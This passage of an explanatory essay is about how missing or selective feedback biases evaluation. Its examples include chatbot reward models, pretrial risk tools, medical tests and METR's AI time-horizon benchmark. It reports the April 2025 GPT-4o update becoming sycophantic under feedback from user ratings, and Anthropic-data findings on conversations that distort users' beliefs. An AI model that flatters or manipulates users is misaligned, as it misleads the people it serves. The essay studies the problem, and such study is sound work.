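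In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Some users may have enjoyed a warm farewell, but the end of a conversation is also a natural time to react to it. The reward model could not distinguish hearts given for the quality of a message from hearts given because of its timing. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal.

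Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users marked messages with a heart. This is strong evidence that the reward model could predict hearts, but it provides little evidence about the 99.9% of messages that received no heart. Hearts were somewhat connected to lasting satisfaction. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages that a new user marked with a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of the user being active in the second week.

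### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

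OpenAI did not say who leaves feedback, or that raters differ from other users. Its account is consistent with the kind of selection in the flattery example, but also with most users enjoying agreement. The case shows that a developer considered user ratings a likely contributor to sycophancy, but not whether missing ratings contributed.

The checks before release had not stopped the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the automatic evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Even when users are assigned to groups at random, those who leave feedback may not be representative of their group.

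OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add an optional testing phase for users interested in giving feedback. Both could help, but long-term ratings leave out users who have quit, and optional testing relies on volunteers, as health studies do.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a false suspicion or dictating what to write to a partner. All three kinds of conversation had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. But the share was below average when the user had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgement, often with signs of regret.

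Every conversation in this sample had a rating, so the result could mean that users like such conversations or that the users who like them are especially willing to leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who rate may differ from other users. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates did not substantially change the rate of such responses, so its scores did not show the strong preference that the raw ratings suggest.

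A change in which users leave ratings can also look like a change in the assistant. If 90 of every 100 ratings concern coding and 10 concern relationships, then halving the number of coding ratings raises the relationship share from 10% to 18%, even if nothing else changes. The share of flagged conversations rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues found that it also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a changing mix of topics cannot explain the whole rise, but they could not rule out a change in which users left ratings.

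### Biases within raters

In the flattery example, every user judged correctly whether an answer had helped, and the error came from which users left feedback. Raters can also misjudge answers, and collecting a rating from every user would not correct that. If 50 of the 200 users whom flattery failed believed it had helped them, a survey of all 500 would show a 70% success rate for flattery, compared with 60% for frankness.

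Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for rater biases in 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Answers with those features may have been better in other ways, so these figures don't prove that raters liked the formatting or jargon itself.

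To isolate each feature, the researchers rewrote answers to add length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. They then compared reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people. On average, the added features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models'. The models and people disagreed most often on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed for more than half of the pairs.

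A reward model can amplify a small bias in the data because it ranks answers by score. If two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus for jargon means the one with more jargon always ranks higher. Training a language model to maximise the score then rewards it for adding jargon wherever possible.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' evidence on flattery is weaker than their paper's title suggests. They report that only structure and jargon were overrepresented among preferred answers, and that reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did. The gap was larger for commercial language models acting as judges, which chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

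Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could also bias raters. A person who has spent hours reading distressing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. Random changes of this kind would mostly cancel out over many ratings, but if a whole workforce is under the same strain, hiring more raters under the same conditions would reproduce the bias. They set out predictions and an audit but have not yet measured any such effect. A full test would need records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which public datasets usually lack. Strain could also cause selection if the most affected raters quit.

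### Correcting for missing ratings

Designers of recommender systems faced this problem before chatbot developers did. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like, so designers cannot assume that the missing ratings resemble the ones they have. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded.

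Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, adapt ideas from that field to language models. They consider actions such as copying an answer, which suggest approval but have no negative counterpart. Their method estimates two probabilities for each answer: p, that the user is satisfied, and t, that the user would act if satisfied. The chance that a user who did nothing was satisfied is then:

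P(satisfied given no action) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

In the flattery example, p is 0.6 for both styles, and t is 0.10 for flattering answers and 0.04 for frank ones. By the formula, 57% of the users who did not approve a flattering answer were satisfied, as were 59% of those who did not approve a frank one. Adding these satisfied users to the ones who clicked gives the correct total of 300 for each style.

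Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which every answer had a rating, hiding some of the ratings in a simulated pattern. On HelpSteer, a reward model that treated silence as dissatisfaction explained 12% of the variation in the true ratings. The full method explained 31%, or 22% without its estimate of who would leave feedback. A standard form of inverse probability weighting explained 6%, less than the uncorrected model. Wang and colleagues say such methods do poorly because they still count silence as a negative rating.

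On another dataset, the gap between the full method and the uncorrected one was much larger when 10% of satisfied users acted than when 90% did. This suggests that corrections matter most when feedback is sparse, as it is in practice. But the researchers created the missing data themselves, so the results do not show how well the method would handle missing feedback from real users.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but clicks alone cannot guarantee that they are. In the original example, the log shows approval for 6% of flattering answers and 2.4% of frank ones. Both styles help 60% of users, but satisfied users click at different rates. The log would show the same figures if flattery helped 60% of users, frankness helped only 24%, and 10% of satisfied users clicked in both cases.

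A developer could distinguish these possibilities by asking 100 randomly chosen users who did not approve a frank answer whether it had helped. If they all replied, about 59 would say yes in the first case and about 22 in the second.

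## Observation: judging AI on outcomes that human decisions allowed to be seen

When American judges decide whether to release someone before trial, they are partly predicting whether that person will miss a court date or commit a crime. The prediction can be checked only if they release the person. A developer can ask users who gave no feedback whether an answer helped, but nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if free. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk-assessment tools for such decisions, and developers have to build and test these tools on selective labels, which are outcomes observed only for the people judges released.

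Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but in court 50 are visibly agitated and 50 are calm. The judge releases only the calm ones.

| | Defendants | Would reoffend if released | Reoffending on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 5 (10%) | 5 of 50 |
| Agitated | 50 | 30 (60%) | None, because all are in jail |
| Everyone | 100 | 35 (35%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

A model that uses only the files cannot tell the two groups apart, so it learns a risk of 10% for everyone. An evaluator using the same records would expect 10 reoffences if the model released all 100 defendants, but there would be 35. The model would look even safer if the judge were better at reading people.

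Demeanour is a realistic example. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* lists it among the things that may influence judges beyond the basic facts of a case. Inverse probability weighting does not help here because, based on the recorded data, every defendant had a 50% chance of release. Each released person therefore counts twice, and the estimate stays at 10%.

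### Lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to recover some of the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. The method, called contraction, requires judges who differ in leniency to see similar defendants, as they would if a court assigned cases at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, an evaluator starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all on record. The evaluator treats the 20 with the highest predicted risk as detained and counts reoffences among the other 70. If 8 of them reoffended, compared with 11 of the strict judge's 70, the model performed better than the strict judge.

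This comparison needs no guesses about jailed defendants, but it cannot test a release rate above 90%. The 10 people the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, so the evaluator learns how the model does after a lenient judge has removed some defendants, not how it would do alone. If lenient judges tend to get minor cases, the comparison is unfair to strict judges.

Records from lenient judges can also narrow the range of possible reoffending rates. In the first example, the records are consistent with any overall rate from 5% to 55%, depending on what the 50 jailed defendants would have done. Suppose a second judge sees 100 similar people and releases all the calm ones and 40 of the agitated ones, and 29 of those 90 reoffend. The remaining 10 could add between 0 and 10 reoffences, so the overall rate must be between 29% and 39%. The 40 extra releases added 24 reoffences, a rate of 60%. Assuming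 the same rate for the last 10 gives the correct overall figure of 35%, but it would give the wrong answer if the second judge had jailed the most dangerous people.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to New York City in a 2018 study. Their model predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court, which the Bureau of Justice Assistance describes as the only legal basis for the decision in the city's non-felony cases. They estimated that the model could reduce such failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures. These figures came from a simulation that filled in jailed defendants' outcomes using released defendants with similar files. That step goes wrong with the agitated defendants. The study's comparison of lenient and strict judges also favoured the model.

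Hidden information also makes it hard to evaluate judges. A judge who jails someone with a harmless-looking file may have made a mistake or may have noticed something the file doesn't show. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Because the estimate is a minimum, it does not imply that the other judges predict well.

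Accurate predictions may not improve decisions, because judges can ignore them. Liu and colleagues note that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted a risk tool, but that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms. Newer methods evaluate the decision as well as the prediction. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a set of these methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them in a real criminal justice setting.

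### Patients who never have the definitive test

Medical researchers had studied the same problem for decades under the name verification bias. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. Suppose doctors give a quick test to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. They then give the definitive test to everyone the quick test flags and to one in ten of the others.

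| | Flagged by quick test | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80, all with definitive test | 20, of whom 2 had definitive test |
| Healthy | 90, all with definitive test | 810, of whom 81 had definitive test |

Among patients with a definitive result, the quick test seems to catch 80 of 82 ill people (98%) and clear only 81 of 171 healthy people (47%). The true rates are 80% and 90%. Inverse probability weighting corrects both estimates if doctors chose the one in ten at random, but not if they chose patients with worrying symptoms that the records omit.

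Some hospital datasets record everyone without a test as healthy, which hides the gap. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study what happens when doctors also test some groups less than others. If 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, but doctors test 80% of the men and 40% of the women regardless of who is ill, the recorded rates will be 8% and 4%. A model trained on those labels could recommend fewer tests for women, which would keep their recorded rate low.

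Chang and Wiens train a model on the tested patients and use it to estimate each untested patient's chance of being ill. They then retrain it on the real and estimated labels, adjusting for how likely each patient was to be tested. In simulations and a partly simulated sepsis task, this reduced the difference in performance between groups without making the model worse overall. The method assumes that the recorded information is enough to predict illness, so it would not have helped with the agitated defendants. It also provides no information about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

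### An ECG model that ranked patients backwards

In the bail example, the model underestimated everyone's risk. Selective labels can also make a model rank people in the wrong order. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) found this for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack or unstable angina. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, shows some cases clearly and misses others. The definitive test is an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, which doctors perform on only a few patients.

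Suppose 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG and 1,000 have a normal one. In each group, 100 patients have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot detect. Another 200 of the patients with abnormal ECGs have a form that it can detect. Doctors test 80% of patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they decide based on symptoms, and test 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

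| | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested patients | Ill, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECG | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Normal ECG | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1%) |

A model trained on tested patients would learn that a normal ECG signals higher risk than an abnormal one. This is true among tested patients, for the same reason that tested people outside health care looked sicker in the COVID-19 example, but it is badly wrong for the untested patients, whom a hospital would most want the model to check.

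Schubert and colleagues looked for this reversal in records from an American emergency department. They took three existing ECG models and trained them further on patients who had the invasive test (2,437 visits), to predict who would then have a stent or bypass operation within 10 days. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits in which patients had neither the invasive test nor a stress test, and checked who had a major adverse cardiovascular event within 30 days.

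They also trained separate models for different forms of the disease, using 14,367 ECGs from patients in Chongqing who had all had the invasive test. They then applied these models to the American patients. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower score means the model tends to rank patients without the outcome higher.

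| What the model learned to predict | Tested patients: stent or bypass | Untested patients: major event |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A hospital that checked the first three models only on tested patients would have thought they worked. But among untested patients, the 10% with the highest unstable-angina scores had a 5.7% rate of major events, compared with 34.3% for the 10% with the lowest scores.

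The two columns measure different outcomes, because untested patients have no invasive test result. A major event can also have causes other than a missed case. Part of the first three models' drop could therefore come from the change of outcome, but that change cannot explain why the blocked-artery and unstable-angina models performed so differently on the same untested patients with the same outcome.

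However, a simpler cause also contributed to the unstable-angina result. Heart attacks accounted for up to 23% of the Chongqing training ECGs without an unstable-angina label, so a model could score well partly by learning that signs of a heart attack mean "not unstable angina". Selection still matters here, because heart attacks would be a much smaller share of an ordinary emergency department's patients.

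Schubert and colleagues isolated the mechanism in a simulation. They made 70% of cases undetectable from the ECG and gradually changed testing from random to fully targeted. The model's score among untested patients fell from above 0.5 to 0.38, even though it estimated risk perfectly among tested patients. Weighting the tested patients by their true chance of being tested prevented this reversal, but required the clinical signs that doctors had seen and the model had not. Weighting them by their ECGs alone did not prevent it. A model trained only on the detectable form stayed useful throughout.

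### Comparing two rules with outcomes missing

An evaluator who cannot recover the missing outcomes may still be able to show that one rule is better than another. Suppose a court's current rule and a proposed one agree on 900 of 1,000 defendants. The two rules are right or wrong together on those 900, whatever the outcomes, so only the other 100 affect the comparison. The court knows the outcomes for 80 of them, and the new rule was right about 60 and the old one about 20, a lead of 40 for the new rule. Even if the old rule was right about all 20 defendants with missing outcomes, the new rule makes 20 fewer errors. If 50 of the 100 outcomes were missing instead, and the new rule still led by 40 among the known ones, it could be 10 behind overall, and the court could not tell from its records which rule was better.

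Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop this reasoning for rules that affect two groups, such as two races. They count errors in each group and compare how often each group gets a given decision. The second measure depends only on the decisions, so missing outcomes do not affect it. The worst case for a challenger is that every missing outcome would have matched the current rule's prediction, and Liu and colleagues prove that this case is the hardest for both groups at once. If a challenger makes fewer errors than the current rule in both groups in that case, it makes fewer whatever the missing outcomes would have been, even if the judge acted on information that was not in the files.

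They also show how to find the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy for both groups, among rules at least as fair as the current one. Sometimes no rule guarantees an improvement, but the current rule still may not be the best. The proof requires a yes-or-no outcome and, for every kind of case, some observed outcomes of each type. A kind of defendant whom judges always jail would violate the second condition.

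Exact answers require stronger assumptions. Among people with the same recorded information, those with and without an observed outcome must be equally likely to reoffend, and every kind of person must have a real chance of having their outcome observed. Inverse probability weighting can then recover the full comparison. Liu and colleagues are still working on applications to real data, so it is unclear how often the guaranteed improvements would be large enough to matter.

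### Models that choose their own future labels

Once a model makes the decisions, it also determines which outcomes its developers see. A bank that uses a model to approve loans can observe repayment only by the people the model approved. If the bank then retrains the model on those loans, an early mistake can become permanent.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a single round of retraining can do as much damage as the model allows. In the paper's example, everyone who applies to a bank for a loan would repay it. A tenth of the applicants have some feature, and the bank's model can either treat everyone alike or favour people with the feature. If the bank could see everyone's outcomes, retraining would lead the model to treat applicants alike and accept them all. But if the model starts with even a slight preference for the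 feature, it accepts only the 10% who have it. They all repay, and retraining on their outcomes alone strengthens the preference as far as it can go. The bank's records then show every loan repaid, even though it rejects 90% of the applicants who would repay.

The example uses a deliberately simple model, and a more flexible one might make a smaller error. But the error does not depend on applicants changing their behaviour, and data from more loans of the same kind would not correct it.

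Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected applicants in the training data and giving each a range of possible repayment rates, based on similar applicants whom the bank accepted, now or in the past. For example, if people with a given credit score repay 60% of the time, and a one-point difference on the model's scale can change the rate by at most 15 percentage points, people one point lower must repay between 45% and 75% of the time. They then train the model to minimize a pessimistic estimate of its error within that range.

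They tested this in a simulated lending market based on real credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 16–24%. The resulting model came closer than any alternative to a model trained on everyone's outcomes. Reusing data from earlier rounds without the ranges did almost no better than training only on the latest accepted applicants.

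In the main tests, the researchers gave the method the true limit on how fast repayment rates change. A real bank cannot learn that limit from accepted applicants alone, because rates might change sharply just below the cut-off. In a separate test, they estimated the limit from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. A bank could do the same and accept the losses from some bad loans, but a court that released defendants at random would put other people at risk.

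### Filling in outcomes where experts agree

Another proposal uses the human decision in place of the missing outcome. Weighting cannot make up for missing outcomes among defendants who are almost never released, such as people arrested for murder in New Hampshire. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest that when experts nearly always make the same decision about a kind of case, they are probably right. A developer first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the predicted chance of the decision that would reveal a case's outcome is below a threshold, such as 5%, the developer records the outcome the experts evidently expected as if it had happened.

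One test of filling in missing labels used calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, taking the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome, whether the child was removed from home within two years, is available only for investigated reports. On the real data, filling in the missing labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few reports that workers were almost certain to dismiss.

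The method did much better on partly artificial data, in which the researchers had made the confident dismissals correct. That shows the method can pass on expert knowledge when the experts are right, but not whether the call workers were right. A test set with filled-in labels has the same limitation. The method also wouldn't solve the problem of the agitated defendants. Their files were identical and the judge released half of the defendants, so the files would give no sign of agreement.

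De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, add a check that the apparent agreement does not come from just one or two experts, as it could if one call worker handles most of the night shift. But they acknowledge that no check on the records can distinguish shared knowledge from a shared mistake. Comparing how often the model recommends a decision for different groups may raise suspicion of bias but cannot prove it.

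Suppose every judge in a city believes that people without a fixed address will not come back to court. The judges jail 980 of 1,000 such defendants, although only 20% would have failed to return if released. The method would record all 980 as failures, and a model trained on the result would put the risk at about 98%. That estimate would also look accurate on a test set completed in the same way. The only evidence against it would be that 16 of the 20 people released came back, and even that evidence would not exist if the judges had jailed all 1,000.

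## Benchmark measurement: human completion times taken only from successes

When someone gives up on a task, nobody learns how long they would have taken to finish it. This missing data affects the time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress that the Berkeley research non-profit METR introduced in March 2025. METR rates most of its test tasks by how long people take to complete them, and counts only successful attempts.

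### How the time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on three sets of tasks. HCAST has software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven research problems in machine learning. SWAA has 66 single steps of up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

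P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β measures how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work alone or how much time it saves people. METR studied time savings separately in a randomised trial. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

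A task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful human attempts. For two times, that is the square root of their product. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very long times than an ordinary average does.

| Tasks | Human attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 558 | 286 (51%) |
| SWAA | 249 | 236 (95%) |

An appendix lists about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, so the failure rate on the longer tasks was between 38% and 49%. The researchers didn't use the same rating method for RE-Bench. They assigned all its tasks a length of eight hours and based the passing score on what people achieved in about that time. They used estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. They also dropped five SWAA tasks that more than one person had failed, which filtered the tasks themselves by whether people completed them.

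METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, which applies the same method to a larger set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human time, for example because too few people had succeeded. METR last added a model in May 2026. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

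### Five attempts at one task

Suppose five people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 3 hours, and three give up after 6 hours. The rating from successes alone is the geometric mean of 2 and 3, or about 2.4 hours, although the other three people worked more than twice that long without finishing.

The three unfinished attempts are censored, because they show only that each person needed more than 6 hours. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such records, can still use them. The simplest version assumes a constant finishing rate, meaning that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour. Together the five people worked for 2 + 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 23 hours and finished twice, so:

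mean time = 23 / 2 = 11.5 hours

median time = 11.5 × ln 2 = 8.0 hours

Under the same assumption, the geometric mean for everyone would be 6.5 hours. This is the fairest figure to compare with METR's rating, and it is 2.6 times that rating.

The answer depends on the assumed distribution of finishing times. Kwa and colleagues found that human times were roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. With that distribution and the spread METR later estimated from repeated successes, the same five attempts give a median of 6.1 hours.

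The finishing rate could also fall over time. If a group contains fast and slow workers, the fast ones finish first and the slow ones remain, so the true median in the example would then be above 8 hours. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses a similar problem with the curves that relate success to task length. An analysis by Hamilton suggested that people's risk of failure per minute falls sharply as a task goes on, but combining tasks of different difficulty can produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task is constant.

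### Why METR left the failures out

Kwa and colleagues explain that it would have been difficult to collect enough attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with time. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes do not apply to AI models. Many people seemed to lack the right expertise, or gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were bored or interrupted.

Dropping some failures is reasonable if the aim is to measure how long a task takes an expert. An attempt by someone who does not know the field is irrelevant, and one abandoned out of boredom after ten minutes provides little information. But if a qualified person works for 6 hours without finishing, the task can take a qualified person more than 6 hours, whatever made them stop.

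Some human failures have causes that also affect models. Suppose a task has two equally promising approaches, each takes 2 hours to try, and only one works. Half the people choose correctly and finish in 2 hours, while the others give up when their first attempt fails. The task gets a rating of 2 hours, although the average would be 3 hours if everyone persisted. A model that picks an approach at random and tries only once will fail half the time on what looks like a 2-hour task.

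Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that using only successes makes the ratings too short and so understates what models can do. They expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Thomas Kwa wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, that people "often failed for non-relevant reasons". Kwa added that the measured lengths would increase if METR used survival analysis to treat a failure after a given number of hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that.

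The note does not estimate the size of that increase, but it does state that different conventions for human times could change the horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, and that using the ordinary average of successful times would raise the averages by about 25%. In the five-person example, the ordinary average of the successes is 2.5 hours, so the choice of average matters far less there than leaving out the failures.

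### Pay and the eight-hour limit

METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. Kwa and colleagues say this encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so they could move to tasks where they expected to earn more.

A person who had contributed a task to HCAST made this objection in May 2025. abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, argued that the ratings would be too low, especially for difficult tasks, because people could drop tasks when they were not making progress and mostly had to stop after eight hours. abstractapplic gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes anywhere from 1 to 100. If the times are evenly spread and everyone works until they finish or reach the limit, the results are:

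| True times | Finish within 8 hours | Rating from successes | Geometric mean of all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 hours | 78% | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 1 to 100 hours | 7% | 4.0 hours | 39 hours |

The successes look the same in both cases because they all took between 1 and 8 hours. The rating excludes the failures, which are the only evidence that one task is much longer.

When nobody completes a task, METR has to estimate how long it takes, and abstractapplic trusts those estimates even less. For abstractapplic's own task, METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom abstractapplic had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. abstractapplic says they reported it honestly, but worries that others might not. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. So estimates could make some tasks look too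 long, while the success filter makes others look too short.

### When people quit for a reason

Survival analysis alone cannot correct the ratings. The calculation above assumes that people who quit would have finished at the same rate as those who carried on, but people who are stuck are more likely to quit.

Suppose 100 people start a task. Half know the software and finish in 2 hours. The others would need 20 hours, but they realise this quickly and leave after 30 minutes. A rating based only on successes would be 2 hours. Correcting for the people who quit by assuming a constant finishing rate gives a mean of 2.5 hours (125 hours of work divided by 50 finishes), but the true mean, if everyone had finished, is 11 hours. The correction barely helps because the people who quit contribute so little working time, and METR's payments encouraged people to quit early.

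The correction can also overestimate the mean. If the three people who gave up after 6 hours had needed only another half hour to finish, the true mean for the five would be 4.9 hours instead of 11.5. They might have stopped that close to finishing because another task paid more, for example, and the available records would be the same.

Kwa and colleagues saw evidence in the attempts that some people lacked expertise and that others gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. The researchers write that they do not know how this selection affected the times of those who succeeded.

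METR could measure how much early quitting shortened the ratings by paying a random sample of the people who quit to go back and finish, or by offering a randomly chosen group a larger bonus for persisting. If the group offered the larger bonus succeeded more often and took longer on average, comparing it with the others would show the size of the effect. Neither method would provide a finishing time for someone who could never complete the task.

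### People with less context, and noisy task lengths

Other errors make METR's tasks look too long. The people METR hires have never seen the project they work on, whereas an employee would usually know it well. Kwa and colleagues tested this with real problems from one of METR's own software projects. On four of these problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One problem took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

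This matters if a firm wants to know what share of its employees' work an AI could do. A model that can handle tasks taking an outsider two hours may replace only a few minutes of an experienced employee's time. In the same test, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. METR therefore advises comparing the horizon with the work of a new employee or freelance contractor who has little background knowledge.

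The success filter biases the ratings even when the context effect is large. If outsiders need 10 hours for a job that staff do in 1, and the successful outsiders average 4 hours, a 4-hour rating is too short for outsiders and too long for staff. The contractors were also more skilled than average software engineers, which Kwa and colleagues say could make the ratings shorter.

Random errors in task lengths can make the strongest models look better than they are. Suppose many tasks truly take 4 hours, but METR rates some at 12 hours and others at 80 minutes by mistake. A model that can do 4-hour tasks will seem to succeed at some 12-hour ones. METR has few tasks that are truly longer, so it has little evidence of where the model's ability ends.

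In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual successful times were within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. Barry then added artificial errors to the lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to guess what the horizons would be with no errors.

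The result suggests that the 50% horizons of the strongest models should be about 30% shorter, although Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, the standard model's estimate fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Estimates for models released before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. As a simpler check, Barry capped every task at eight hours, which shortened recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

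This correction does not cover the success filter. Barry assumed that an error was as likely to double a length as to halve it, but leaving out failures usually makes tasks look shorter. The spread of errors also came from successful attempts. Barry lists accounting for failures as a reasonable change but did not attempt it. The true lengths would have to be about 43% longer than the ratings for all tasks to cancel a 30% reduction. METR has not published an estimate of how much longer they are.

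### A time horizon for people

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a 50% time horizon for people. They expected it to be about eight hours, since METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, but it was about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low because the payments caused many of the failures.

The success filter would lower the figure even if nobody quit early. Suppose people work until they finish or reach eight hours, and half of them complete a particular task, so its median time is 8 hours. Everyone who succeeded took less than that, and with a constant finishing rate the geometric mean of their times is about 2.5 hours. The calculation would therefore treat this as a 2.5-hour task that people have a 50% chance of completing, and put their horizon at 2.5 hours instead of 8. With log-normal times and the spread from Barry's note, the horizon would be 4.3 hours.

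This happens because, in the human horizon, failures count toward the success rate but not toward the task length. Early quitting therefore may not explain the whole gap between 8 hours and 1.5. An AI that performed like these people would also get a horizon of 2.5 hours. A reader might think the AI could do about a third of a day's work, when it was as likely to finish a task as a person who had the whole day.

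*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI models with people's success rates at each task length. By METR's fitted curves, the 50% horizon is 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 98 minutes for people. GPT-5 is more reliable than people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. The horizon measured by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

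Both curves use the same task lengths, so comparing them doesn't require treating a length as the time a typical person needs. But the result depends heavily on why people failed. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell with task length almost exactly as people's did, so the two curves crossed at a task length of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The crossing point fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that better-motivated people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% implied by METR's curve.

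### The level of the horizon and its growth

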